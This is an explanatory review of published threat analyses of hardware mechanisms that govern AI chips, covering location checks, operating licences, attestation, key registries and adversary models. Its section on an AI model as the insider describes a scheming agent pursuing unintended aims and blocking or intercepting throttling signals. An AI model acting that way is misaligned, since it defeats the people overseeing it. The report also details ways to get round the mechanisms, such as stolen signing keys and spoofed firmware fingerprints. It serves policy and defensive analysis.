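# Published threat analyses of hardware-enabled governance mechanisms for AI chips

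## What hardware-enabled governance is and which threat analyses exist

Hardware-enabled governance uses the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models to check compliance with rules about AI or enforce them. The rules might come from a government, a treaty or a chip designer's terms of sale. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function in an AI chip, or in equipment attached to one, that applies these rules by reporting on, verifying or limiting how people use the chip. Some mechanisms need new silicon, but others need only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, and could in principle work on chips that data centres already own.

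Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a few companies dominate the supply chain, with Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules aimed at those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

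The most immediate use is export control. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but chips are hard to track once they leave the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. As of late 2026, chip tracking is in commercial use through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, and a bill on chip tracking, the Chip Security Act, is before the US Congress.

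Similar mechanisms are common in other products. An iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. These features mostly protect a device's owner against outsiders. With hardware-enabled governance, the owner may want the mechanism to fail and has physical access to the chip for years. CNAS and O'Gara et al. both warn that commercial chip security is not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

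### Four families of mechanism

To verify a chip's location, a landmark server (a server at a known place) sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the two, and several servers together can narrow the region. The aim is usually to establish only a rough location. CNAS describes a country-level check that would confirm a chip is not in China without revealing its precise address or any information about its work. The check only provides information unless someone attaches a consequence to the result, such as disabling a chip whose location nobody can confirm.

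An operating licence is a signed permission, limited by time or amount of computation, without which a chip slows down or stops. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, divided such a scheme into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that takes effect when the licence runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or clock cycles. In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its performance. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock features of processors that customers own. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design that relies on a firmware update, which some existing chips could potentially support within a year. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes a new chip with thousands of "security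 blocks" spread across it, each of which checks licences independently, so that an attacker who defeats a few of them gains little.

Verified reporting of workloads would address a weakness in existing law. The EU AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators get these figures from developers and have no independent technical means of checking them. A chip could supply signed measurements instead. The simplest report is a count of the computation performed. A harder one classifies the work, for instance as AI training or weather simulation. The most demanding confirms a detail, such as the absence of a prohibited dataset, without showing the verifier the data or the model. Confidence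 in the reports falls as they become more demanding. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but finds no systematic test against users who disguise their workloads.

Limits on use restrict what a working chip may do. The best-known versions target the size of a computing cluster, because training a frontier model takes many chips with very fast connections between them. Under a "fixed set", a chip communicates at full speed only with the other chips in its own pod; one proposal would keep traffic beyond the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. Under an adjustable cap, a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines a small, auditable "guarantee processor", which observes the AI chip and checks compliance with agreed rules, with a secure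 enclosure that reveals tampering or reacts to it. The flexHEG *Memo* (2024) lists possible rules, including a maximum size for a training run, mandatory safety evaluations during large runs, and model weights that only other flexHEG devices can use.

A governance scheme can combine mechanisms from different families. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexHEGs, suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's licence only after auditors receive evidence that recent use met the rules. An owner who forged that evidence would then receive a genuine licence, so a weakness in one family can defeat another.

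### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

All four families require a distant party to verify messages from a chip in somebody else's building, or the chip to verify messages from a distant party. Most of this verification relies on public-key signatures. A signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the private key, but can't use the public key to produce new signatures. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

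With secure boot, a chip checks at startup that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and doesn't run the firmware otherwise. An old version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature, so some chips add rollback protection, which stores a minimum version number and rejects firmware below it.

No earlier component can verify the one that performs the first check. Engineers call this starting point the root of trust. In Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, it relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. If the root of trust fails, every later check fails with it, possibly without any outward sign.

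Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant verifier which chip it is and what software it is running. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a particular chip abroad still runs approved firmware. When the chip was made, it received or generated a device identity key, which is a private key stored only on that chip. The matching public key went into a registry. The regulator can then check the firmware as follows.

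1. The regulator's server picks a fresh random number, *n*, and sends it to the chip. Such a number is called a nonce.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint, *h*, of the firmware it has loaded. Any change to the firmware would give a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the two values together with its device identity key and returns *h* and the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *n*, *h*).
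4. The server looks up the chip's public key, checks *s* against *n* and *h*, and compares *h* with a list of approved firmware.

The nonce prevents an owner from recording a good answer, changing the firmware and replaying the recording at every later inspection. The signature ties the answer to one key, and the fingerprint ties it to one version of the firmware. The same exchange can check location if the server times the reply, or report workload if a count of operations replaces *h*.

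A successful exchange shows that something with the private key signed those values, but not that the key exists in only one place or that the values were true before the chip signed them. O'Gara and colleagues make the second point about secure cryptographic modules, which produce corrupt output from corrupt input even when they process it correctly. Many designs therefore measure and sign inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. The H100 has one, along with secure boot and attestation. However, Nvidia built those features for cloud customers who share hardware with strangers, and Ansari quotes RAND's warning that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

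Even this small example depends on several parties whose honesty the exchange never tests. Someone at the factory handled the keys or the machine that made them, someone keeps the registry and could swap one public key for another, and someone decides which firmware is approved. Each of these is a trust assumption, meaning a person, organisation, key, device or server that a mechanism relies on to behave correctly but does not check.

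### The published analyses

The documents come from a small field. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published its working paper in December 2024 and the more technical *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne and colleagues, earlier in 2024. RAND published the working paper by Kulp and colleagues (2024) and a workshop's proceedings. Brass and Aarne wrote about chip location for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. The flexHEG team followed its memo with an interim report and a three-part series, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned.

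| Document | Date | Mechanism | Kind | Security discussion: length or main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (Aarne and colleagues) | January 2024 | Verification and operating licences, through a security module | Policy report with a sketched design | Defences for three levels of hostility |
| RAND (Kulp and colleagues), and workshop proceedings | 2024 (working paper) | Operating licences; fixed sets of chips | Design proposal; record of a discussion | Limits of existing chip security against physical attack |
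| IAPS (Brass and Aarne) | 2024 | Location verification | Feasibility study of one proposal | Authenticity of the chip's timed replies |
| FlexHEG *Memo* | August 2024 | Guarantee processor and secure enclosure | Design proposal | No separate threat section |
| CNAS | December 2024 | Location, licences, bandwidth limits | Policy review | A paragraph on well-resourced attackers |
| FlexHEG interim report and series, including Petrie and Aarne | 2024 to 2025 | Guarantee processor and secure enclosure | Design proposal | Three-page threat appendix in *Part II*, which runs to about 60 pages |
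| O'Gara and colleagues | 2025 | All four families | Review | Four "Attacks" subsections, each about a page or less, and two to three pages on tampering |
| Petrie | 2025 | Operating licences, through embedded off-switches | Design proposal | A catalogue of attacks, from design flaws to a compromised supply chain |
| Ansari | April 2026 | 20 mechanisms | Review | One subsection on physical attacks, with short notes on each mechanism |

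A design proposal lists the attacks its author thought of and explains how the design would counter them. This is useful, but it omits any attack the author did not foresee. In a security audit, by contrast, an outsider tries to break an existing system. For much of this field, an auditor would have nothing to examine, as Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have no functional prototypes.

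The reviews cover more ground, but they are less independent than their number suggests. Aarne worked on the first CNAS report, the IAPS study and the flexHEG series. Kulp and Petrie, whose own designs appear in the table, both co-wrote the ten-author review by O'Gara and colleagues. That review also drew on an August 2024 workshop with hardware security specialists, so it had some input from outside the field. Ansari's review shares no authors with the others, but it is a literature survey and takes many of its technical claims from the documents it covers. It sorts 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Roughly half of them are not built into chips, such as billing records, identity checks on cloud customers and building inspections.

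### Grading a trust assumption

To compare how these documents treat the parties they rely on, this report gives each trust assumption one of three grades. An assumption is "examined" if the document states what follows from a failure and offers a defence or describes the remaining risk. It is "named only" if the document mentions the party but does not meet that standard, and "unmentioned" if the document does not mention the party.

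Suppose the maker of a shop's card terminal publishes a security description. The maker explains that the terminal keeps its secret keys in a small module, that a thief with those keys could impersonate the terminal to the bank, and that the module erases them when anyone opens the case, although a well-equipped laboratory might still extract them. The assumption that the keys stay secret is therefore examined. The maker also mentions the bank's server, which approves each payment, but doesn't say what happens if an intruder controls it, so the server is only named. The technician who loaded the keys before delivery, and could have kept a copy, is unmentioned, and a reader who checked only the quality of the key module would not think to ask about him.

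The grades measure written attention and provide little evidence of how safe a design is. In the example, the maker examined the key module and admitted a gap in it, while the technician may have been honest. Length also affects the grades, since a memo of a few pages has less room to discuss consequences than a sixty-page report.

A grade can also depend on what a paper leaves out of scope. The flexHEG *Memo* calls for a mechanism that nobody can bypass without permanently disabling the device, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. In a footnote, it excludes the security of the assembly chain from the proposal and gives factory inspection and tracing components in transit as examples of what a solution might involve. It does not describe what a dishonest factory could do to the finished device, so the people who assemble the hardware count as named only.

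## Which adversaries the analyses assume

A threat model states who might attack a system, with what access and resources, and to what end. Security engineers call the attacker an adversary, whatever their wider intentions. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report, notes that the adversary may simply be a company that wants to evade a regulation. Analyses that assume different adversaries can reach opposite conclusions about the same chip, because a seal that deters one owner from tampering may not stop another.

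Three of the published analyses sort adversaries explicitly, each on a different basis.

| Analysis | Basis for sorting | Categories | Protection the authors consider adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Hostility of the setting | Minimally, covertly and openly adversarial | Tamper evidence where inspectors can visit occasionally; movement towards tamper-proofing to make visits less necessary |
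| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Purpose of the mechanism | Domestic oversight; treaty verification; treaty enforcement; protection of AI systems | Tamper evidence against covert adversaries; a response that disables the chip against overt ones |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Resources of the adversary | Commercial, non-state and nation-state | Circumvention that costs more than compliance for commercial and non-state actors; detectable traces for states |

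### Secret and open cheating

A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape notice, whereas an overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne put AI companies under domestic regulation in the covert group. Such a company may run the chips in its own data centre or use them through a cloud provider. Because any employee might become a whistleblower, Petrie and Aarne expect only a few trusted people to take part. They also expect the company to tamper physically with only the small number of chips it could plausibly report as lost. A firmware flaw would suit the company better, since the company could deny having known about it. Their own example suggests that a conspiracy could be larger, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the modifications that let the company's cars pass emissions tests.

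States under treaty verification are also assumed to be covert adversaries, because an open breach would be apparent without a verification system. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the attack. Under treaty enforcement, the chips themselves must enforce a state's promise about future use. In this case, the state may renounce the treaty and assign thousands of experts to attack chips it already owns.

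Suppose a state holds 100,000 chips in sealed enclosures and has promised not to use them for very large training runs. If it wants to cheat in secret, a broken seal is a risk, because an inspector who finds it can alert the other signatories. If the state has already announced that it is leaving the treaty, a broken seal reveals nothing new, and the chips still work. To stop the state then, the enclosure would have to disable each chip before anyone reached the part that checks compliance. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for claims about past use, but want a tamper response for promises about future use.

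Tamper evidence also depends on physical inspection. CNAS wrote in its January 2024 report that tamper evidence could be enough if occasional physical inspections are possible. No inspector will visit a smuggled chip, so even an owner who would otherwise fear detection has little to worry about.

As the flexHEG team developed its design, it seems to have relied more on inspectors and other people outside the chip for part of the system's security. The 2024 flexHEG *Memo* expressed the hope that checks inside the device would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and "even human inspections". By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted randomised inspections, intelligence agencies and incentives for whistleblowers among the protections.

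Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware in general, using the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material, as the model. If a signatory attacks its own chips, the attack should leave traces that others can find later. This standard works when a state wants to stay in the treaty. But tiers that rank adversaries by resources don't distinguish a state that has stopped hiding its attacks, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to treaty enforcement. It also doesn't carry over to smuggled chips, because their holders never agreed to inspections.

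### What an attacker can afford

The resource tiers are more useful for predicting the kinds of attack. Ansari describes commercial actors as trying to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, mostly without touching the hardware. They might exploit weak firmware checks, disguise a workload or find a flaw in how a chip validates licences. Existing techniques, such as properly enforced secure boot, can in principle deal with these attacks.

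Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions could also carry out selective physical attacks. Some infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and others disturb its voltage so that a check gives the wrong result. Both are possible with commercially available equipment. Ansari sees a particular problem here for embedded off-switches, which spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block has a budget of about 40,000 transistors, which seems barely enough once a designer adds the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. A flexHEG enclosure lets the designer concentrate those defences on one perimeter, but this creates a single point of failure.

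Nation-states have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer it completely. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for them, to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried that a state could compromise the supply chain and put a backdoor (a hidden means of access or control) into an entire production run. This concern is hard to reconcile with tamper evidence as the standard for states, because a seal fitted at the end of production can't reveal tampering at earlier stages. Ansari does mention cutting chips open to examine their cross-sections, which might reveal a backdoor if the examiner had a trustworthy design for comparison.

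Features already on the market are designed to resist a much weaker adversary. A December 2024 CNAS working paper points out that the H100's weakness against physical attack leaves it open to insiders at US laboratories as well as to foreign buyers of smuggled chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on trusted execution environments, traces the weakness to the assumptions in current products that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access will not attack. Hardware-enabled governance drops the assumption about physical access because the suspected party usually owns the building where the chips are kept. O'Gara and colleagues therefore ask for protection against well-resourced actors, potentially including states.

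### The "secure enough" argument

None of these analyses requires perfect security. Petrie and Aarne want the cost of circumvention to outweigh the benefits "for most actors in most circumstances". Ansari applies a similar test to commercial and non-state actors. In December 2024, CNAS argued more narrowly that an enclosure can deter tampering if the attempt is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip.

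1. The adversary compares costs with gains, and holds back when the costs are higher.
2. The costs include both the work of the attack and the penalty for getting caught.
3. The adversary has to free many chips from the mechanism to gain much.
4. Every additional chip raises the cost, through more labour or a greater chance of discovery.

A simple inequality brings these together. Let *F* be the cost of developing an attack, *c* the cost of applying it to one chip, *n* the number of chips and *b* the value of one freed chip. Let *p* be the probability of getting caught and *L* the resulting loss. The mechanism deters the adversary if

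*F* + *nc* + *pL* > *nb*.

As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and $20,000 to apply to each chip, and a freed chip is worth $15,000. Freeing 10,000 chips would cost $201 million and bring in $150 million, so the adversary would lose money even if it were never caught. The defense makes attacks unprofitable, though they remain possible.

Nobody seems to know *c*. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably compromise today's best secure enclosures, and say that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Without that number, a policymaker can't tell whether a given enclosure satisfies the inequality. The calculation is also different for an overt adversary, which has already accepted whatever penalty follows from breaking the rules. Getting caught adds no further penalty, so only the technical barriers can deter it.

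How many chips an adversary must compromise depends on what it wants. A state trying to escape a licensing scheme may need thousands or millions of working chips, while a thief who wants the weights of a valuable model (the numbers that training produces) may need to compromise only one device. *Petrie and Aarne* make this distinction themselves. An enclosure could therefore be secure enough for licensing but inadequate for protecting a model.

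They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that its impromptu inspections made secret violations more costly. It is a poor precedent because the convention has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

### When one secret unlocks many chips

The premise that every extra chip raises the cost seems reasonable for physical attacks, because somebody has to open each device, but it fails if the adversary can steal one secret that works on all of them. In the invented example, suppose the theft costs $10 million and using the secret on another chip costs almost nothing. The adversary breaks even at 667 chips. At 10,000 chips, it spends $10 million to gain $150 million, and a better enclosure wouldn't change the result.

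Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that can contain a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the material. Breaking the enclosure changes the irregularities and so destroys the key. If the chip needs that key to decrypt its firmware, it should no longer run after the enclosure is broken. But a sophisticated adversary could unlock all of its own devices with one usable copy of the firmware, and they note that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

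The keys that authorise chips to operate raise the same problem. With embedded off-switches, a physical attacker would have to defeat many separate blocks, but every block would accept a licence signed with a stolen key. The theft would also leave no broken seal for an inspector to find, so it would suit a covert adversary as well as an overt one.

The flexHEG threat appendix does include this danger. Petrie and Aarne list six classes of attack. The last is an attack on the infrastructure that authorises devices, and their example is stolen authorisation keys. They then return to the six classes in their four scenarios, as follows.

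| Attack class | Scenarios that return to it |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in firmware | Domestic oversight; treaty enforcement |
| Errors in the logic that checks the rules | Domestic oversight; treaty enforcement |
| Physical tampering | Domestic oversight; treaty verification; treaty enforcement |
| Backdoors from design or manufacture | Treaty verification; treaty enforcement |
| Secret changes to a cluster's configuration | Domestic oversight |
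| Attacks on the authorisation infrastructure | None |

The scenario about protecting AI systems includes outside attackers and rogue employees who want model weights and access to protected chips, but it doesn't cover theft of the keys that authorise the devices. The end of the appendix lists "secure update mechanisms" among technical measures, without describing what a thief could do with stolen keys or how anyone would recover. Under the proposal in the main text of the same document, enough pre-specified stakeholders must approve any update to the rules, so one stolen key might not be sufficient to change them.

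The omission affects the appendix's estimate of how hard cheating would be. Petrie and Aarne reason that a state might have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators to escape licensing restrictions, and they discuss the equipment, time and success rate this would require. A state with the authorisation keys could issue its own licences without modifying any accelerators.

### The controller as adversary

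In the scenarios so far, the mechanism's controller is honest and the adversary is usually the chip's owner. An owner may instead worry that whoever designs, updates or licenses the mechanism will misuse it.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could introduce backdoors into a flexHEG to sabotage another country's AI chips. The chips might fail obviously, on a signal or at a set time, or they might make small, unpredictable errors that slow down AI development while the cause stays hidden. They compare the second kind of sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. A state that helps to design the hardware could also leave a weakness for its own later use, such as an enclosure that fails against one type of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out.

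Their design goals exclude backdoors for surveillance or control, which would harm the owner, and deliberate flaws that would let an insider escape the rules. They suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is a processor whose circuits are configured after manufacture, since outsiders could audit the configuration. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip.

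Stronger enforcement also gives a saboteur more to exploit. A flexHEG enclosure that permanently disables a chip when it senses an intruder is useful against an overt adversary, but it would also disable the chip if somebody set off the sensor on purpose. A hostile controller would want to trigger this feature more than any other.

Both CNAS reports argue that governance mechanisms don't need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. The December 2024 paper cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The stated purpose of this US National Security Agency device was to improve security, but it had a built-in backdoor through which officials could read private data. The paper also says that operating licences need not allow remote shutdown at will, which it does not advocate, and that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several governments and companies. Those safeguards would limit sudden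 or unilateral action, but a controller who refuses to renew a licence can still stop the chip when the current one expires. The owner's protection therefore depends largely on the length of the licence.

Ansari regards this as a political problem that engineers cannot solve alone. Whoever can disable chips remotely has leverage over every country that imports them, and at present that power would lie mainly with the United States. The IAEA is an imperfect comparison because it works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors remotely. Some proposals would divide the authority among several countries, but Ansari found no detailed design.

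In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location-tracking features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia denied it, the broadcaster TRT World reported. The feature Nvidia described was optional, unreleased software that customers would install themselves. It would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs.

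An optional location check that customers know about is not a hidden backdoor, and the report gives no evidence that a backdoor exists. But customers can't easily confirm Nvidia's denial, because they would have to trust its software, its servers, and chips whose complete designs they can't inspect. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* adds that even if the manufacturer is honest, users must also trust the physical chip, which could differ from the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats from design through fabrication and finds that no single countermeasure is sufficient. Nvidia might therefore struggle to prove to Beijing that its chips have no backdoor, even if it cooperated fully.

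### An AI model as the insider

All of these adversaries are people or organisations. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) object that proposals for hardware governance concentrate on people who are not authorised to have the chip, and neglect the possibility that the AI model running on it is the threat. Ordinary access control assumes that an accountable person starts every process, so a system that has authorised the person can treat the process as legitimate. An AI agent with broad permissions breaks this assumption, because it may pursue aims that its user never intended. It could do so on a chip that passes every check, in an approved country with a valid licence and approved firmware.

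The objection fairly describes the analyses above. The CNAS analysis and Petrie and Aarne's both consider insiders, but only employees. The objection also weakens the "secure enough" argument, which relies on an adversary who can be deterred by expense, inspections and penalties. A fine or a broken treaty can deter a company or a state, but there is little reason to assume that it would deter a model.

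Ma and colleagues propose hardware controls that slow AI work on a running chip instead of switching the whole chip off. The controls restrict parts of the memory system, such as the size and speed of a cache that holds frequently used data. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, cutting a resource to one eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Ma and colleagues argue that this would either allow time for an investigation or force the model's operator, human or otherwise, to switch to a weaker model.

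In their threat model, the adversary may be an AI model, a malicious person or both. The model may run code and interact with the operating system, and the person may have physical access to the chip. But they assume that neither can alter the chip's hardware, so their analysis does not cover the physical attacks that concern Ansari and the flexHEG team, or a state with a circuit-editing laboratory. Most of the other analyses do not cover a scheming AI model.

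The controls also need something to activate them. In one version, the chip itself would detect dangerous behaviour, which depends on progress in understanding what models are doing. In the other, a trusted authority sends a signal from outside. Ma and colleagues recognise that a model or a person might try to intercept or block this signal, and they require the chip to verify it cryptographically. Verification would protect against forged signals but not blocked ones, and a chip that never received the signal would continue at full speed. Under an operating licence, by contrast, a chip that receives nothing eventually slows down or stops. Ma and colleagues describe the authority as trusted but do not say what happens if it is dishonest or an intruder takes control of it.

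## Device identity keys and remote attestation

A device identity key belongs to one chip, so a thief who copies it can impersonate only that chip. If a location scheme had been in force when the smuggler in the CNAS case shipped 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China, he would have needed copies of 2,400 different keys to make all the chips appear to still be in Malaysia. Extracting the keys one chip at a time would be slow, but a dishonest factory employee might have had the whole set on one disk. Attestation therefore depends on the chip and on everyone who handles or vouches for its key.

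The rest of this section follows the identity key of a hypothetical chip, number 4471. Its owner says it is in a data centre in Malaysia, and a regulator wants to confirm that it is there and runs approved firmware.

### Making the key

An AI chip can get its private key in two ways. A machine at the factory can generate the key, copy it into the chip and delete the original, or the chip can generate the key itself. O'Gara and colleagues consider the second method more secure. With the first, the regulator relies on the factory to delete the original. If an employee keeps a copy, another device can use it to answer the regulator's challenges. Because the key is genuine, the signature would pass every check, and the regulator would believe it was in contact with the original chip, which might be in another country.

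*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists six assumptions behind current trusted execution environments such as Intel's. One is that nobody, including the manufacturer, learned the chip's root secret during production. The sixth is that nobody can forge an attestation, which depends partly on the manufacturer not knowing the attestation keys.

A chip that generates its own key avoids the copying step but still needs an honest manufacturer, because one that secretly altered the chip's source of random numbers might be able to predict the keys. The chip must also store a random key in permanent memory, such as a row of tiny fuses, which someone with imaging equipment may be able to read.

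A physically unclonable function in the chip's circuits, rather than in its enclosure, avoids storing the key permanently. The chip recomputes the key at every start, and the manufacturer can neither predict nor control the result. *Research Directions* treats this as a very good candidate but adds that its security limits need more study. Heat and voltage disturb the measurements, so the chip has to correct errors to get the same key each time. Petrie and Aarne point out that the chip also has to read the key to use it. The key then passes through ordinary circuits, where a well-equipped attacker might observe it. The technique therefore seems more useful against a factory that keeps records of keys than against an owner with the laboratory equipment to extract them.

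Sanctum, an academic processor design that uses physically unclonable functions for attestation, assumes the manufacturer may try to read the chip's secret but will build the chip as designed. *Research Directions* assumes the manufacturer may also change the design. In that case a physically unclonable function is not enough, and the regulator would also need evidence that the finished chip matches a published design.

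### Certificates and the key directory

The regulator can't use a public key until someone connects it to chip 4471. Usually the chipmaker does this with a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip. Chipmakers tend to keep their most valuable signing key, the root key, out of daily use. They use it to sign a certificate for a second key, and use that second key to sign the certificates for individual chips. The regulator checks each signature in this chain, back to a root key that it already trusts. Whoever holds the signing keys is called the certificate authority.

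A dishonest authority, or a thief with one of its signing keys, could certify a key that exists only in software on an ordinary server. Every signature in the chain would be valid, so the regulator would believe the server was chip 4471, or some other chip that nobody ever made. This is more serious than the theft of a device key, because one signing key can be used to certify any number of false chips. The cost of deceiving the regulator about one more chip would fall almost to zero in the "secure enough" calculation.

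A registry of public keys limits this damage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest one that lets a verifier check a chip's attestations against an ownership record. It would expose an invented chip that nobody had bought, but not a false key that the registry's keeper had entered under a real chip's number. In that case the regulator would accept the fake chip and reject the real one, so an honest owner would look like a smuggler.

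The flexHEG design also needs such a directory because each guarantee processor has to look up the other's public key before two devices in a cluster exchange data. Petrie and Aarne write that the processor can either request the key from an external governance system, which approves the connection and sends the key, or look it up in a locally stored table. They expect the accelerator's manufacturer to typically provide the table, and note that Nvidia already supports local attestation checks for machines without an internet connection.

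A table from one American company would be hard to accept in an international agreement. In a footnote, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors the manufacture of flexHEGs could publish its own table, so that third parties could check the tables against each other. If Nvidia's table and a Chinese monitor's table listed different keys for chip 4471, anyone could see the discrepancy.

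Comparing tables would work well against someone who changes an entry after production, but less well against a dishonest factory. If all the monitors copy their entries from the same factory computer, a false key will appear in every table, so each monitor would need to get the public key from the chip itself. Comparing tables also can't reveal a copied private key, because every table would list the correct public key for chip 4471 and answers signed with the copied key would match it.

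### The key in the owner's building

Once the chip is in use, its private key is in a building that the suspected party may control. Confidential computing is the industry's name for using trusted execution environments to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia's version, then in early access, did not claim to be secure against sophisticated physical tampering. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites an Nvidia white paper from August 2025 for much the same limit. Nvidia's version also relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, which may come from Intel or AMD, so a regulator who trusts a GPU's attestation may also be trusting a second company's chip.

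Since 2025, researchers with physical access have recovered attestation keys from server processors and shown that this also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel and AMD have replied that such attacks are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigation for this reason. Intel (2025) did not change its earlier statement on scope.

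These replies are reasonable for the customers the products were designed to serve. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, explains that a fix would require changes to the processor's hardware. It adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected, because an attacker needs physical access to them. This protection depends on trusting whoever guards the building. A cloud customer can choose a provider with a reputation to protect, but under hardware-enabled governance the guards may work for the chip's owner, in which case they would not keep the owner out.

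O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a chip can prevent its owner from reading its private keys. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists tamper protection and chip location verification as unsolved problems.

Petrie and Aarne think software checks that rely on these environments may still be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. For treaties, they suggest the checks as a temporary measure, supported by tamper evidence, intelligence agencies and extra sensors. The 2025 results weaken the domestic argument. The researchers Intel credits worked at two American universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, so a company might manage something similar with a small team that is easier to hide.

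A compromised device can also deceive other devices. In a flexHEG cluster, each device encrypts its outgoing data with a single temporary key and shares that key with every device allowed to read the data. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who compromises one recipient could use the key to read the sender's messages or forge new ones. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their traffic with their private keys, which would expose the forgeries unless the attacker had also copied the sender's private key.

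### The list of approved firmware

Once the regulator has a valid signature from chip 4471, it can compare the firmware's fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The chipmaker would most likely maintain this list, since it writes the firmware. If a mistake or a bribe puts a version with a serious flaw on the list, the regulator will believe that the chip follows the rules while its owner exploits the flaw. If the list is outdated, an owner who promptly installs a security update will wrongly fail the check until someone adds the new fingerprint.

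Even with a correct list, a match proves only that the chip reported a known version. Petrie and Aarne note that auditors may struggle to verify that firmware on a proprietary chip works as intended, so the regulator may have to accept the chipmaker's description of it. They also note that physical attacks can make some chips accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. If that firmware took its own fingerprint, it could report an approved version's fingerprint instead.

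Petrie and Aarne describe an approach that relies less on a fixed list. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing systems that would produce a credible record of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's version, hardware keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check the signatures and judge whether the work complied with the rules.

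The auditor's judgement then replaces the list, but the developer has to reveal its software and data. Petrie and Aarne hope to automate the checks so that developers could keep both private. Either way, a developer can still do other work with ordinary software that keeps no record.

### Withdrawing a stolen key

If a regulator learns that somebody has copied a chip's key, verifiers need to start rejecting that key, because the signature on the chip's certificate remains valid. A revocation service publishes a list of withdrawn keys for verifiers to check. If the service fails, or an intruder removes an entry from the list, verifiers will continue to accept attestations signed with the copied key. A dishonest operator of the service could also withdraw the keys of working chips, which would then fail every attestation check. If the chips needed a successful attestation to renew their licences,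 the operator could effectively shut them down.

A stolen key can be revoked only after someone notices the theft, and a copied key is hard to detect. The regulator might become suspicious if responses from two countries used the same key on one day, but a smuggler would presumably stop the original chip from responding and use the copied key instead.

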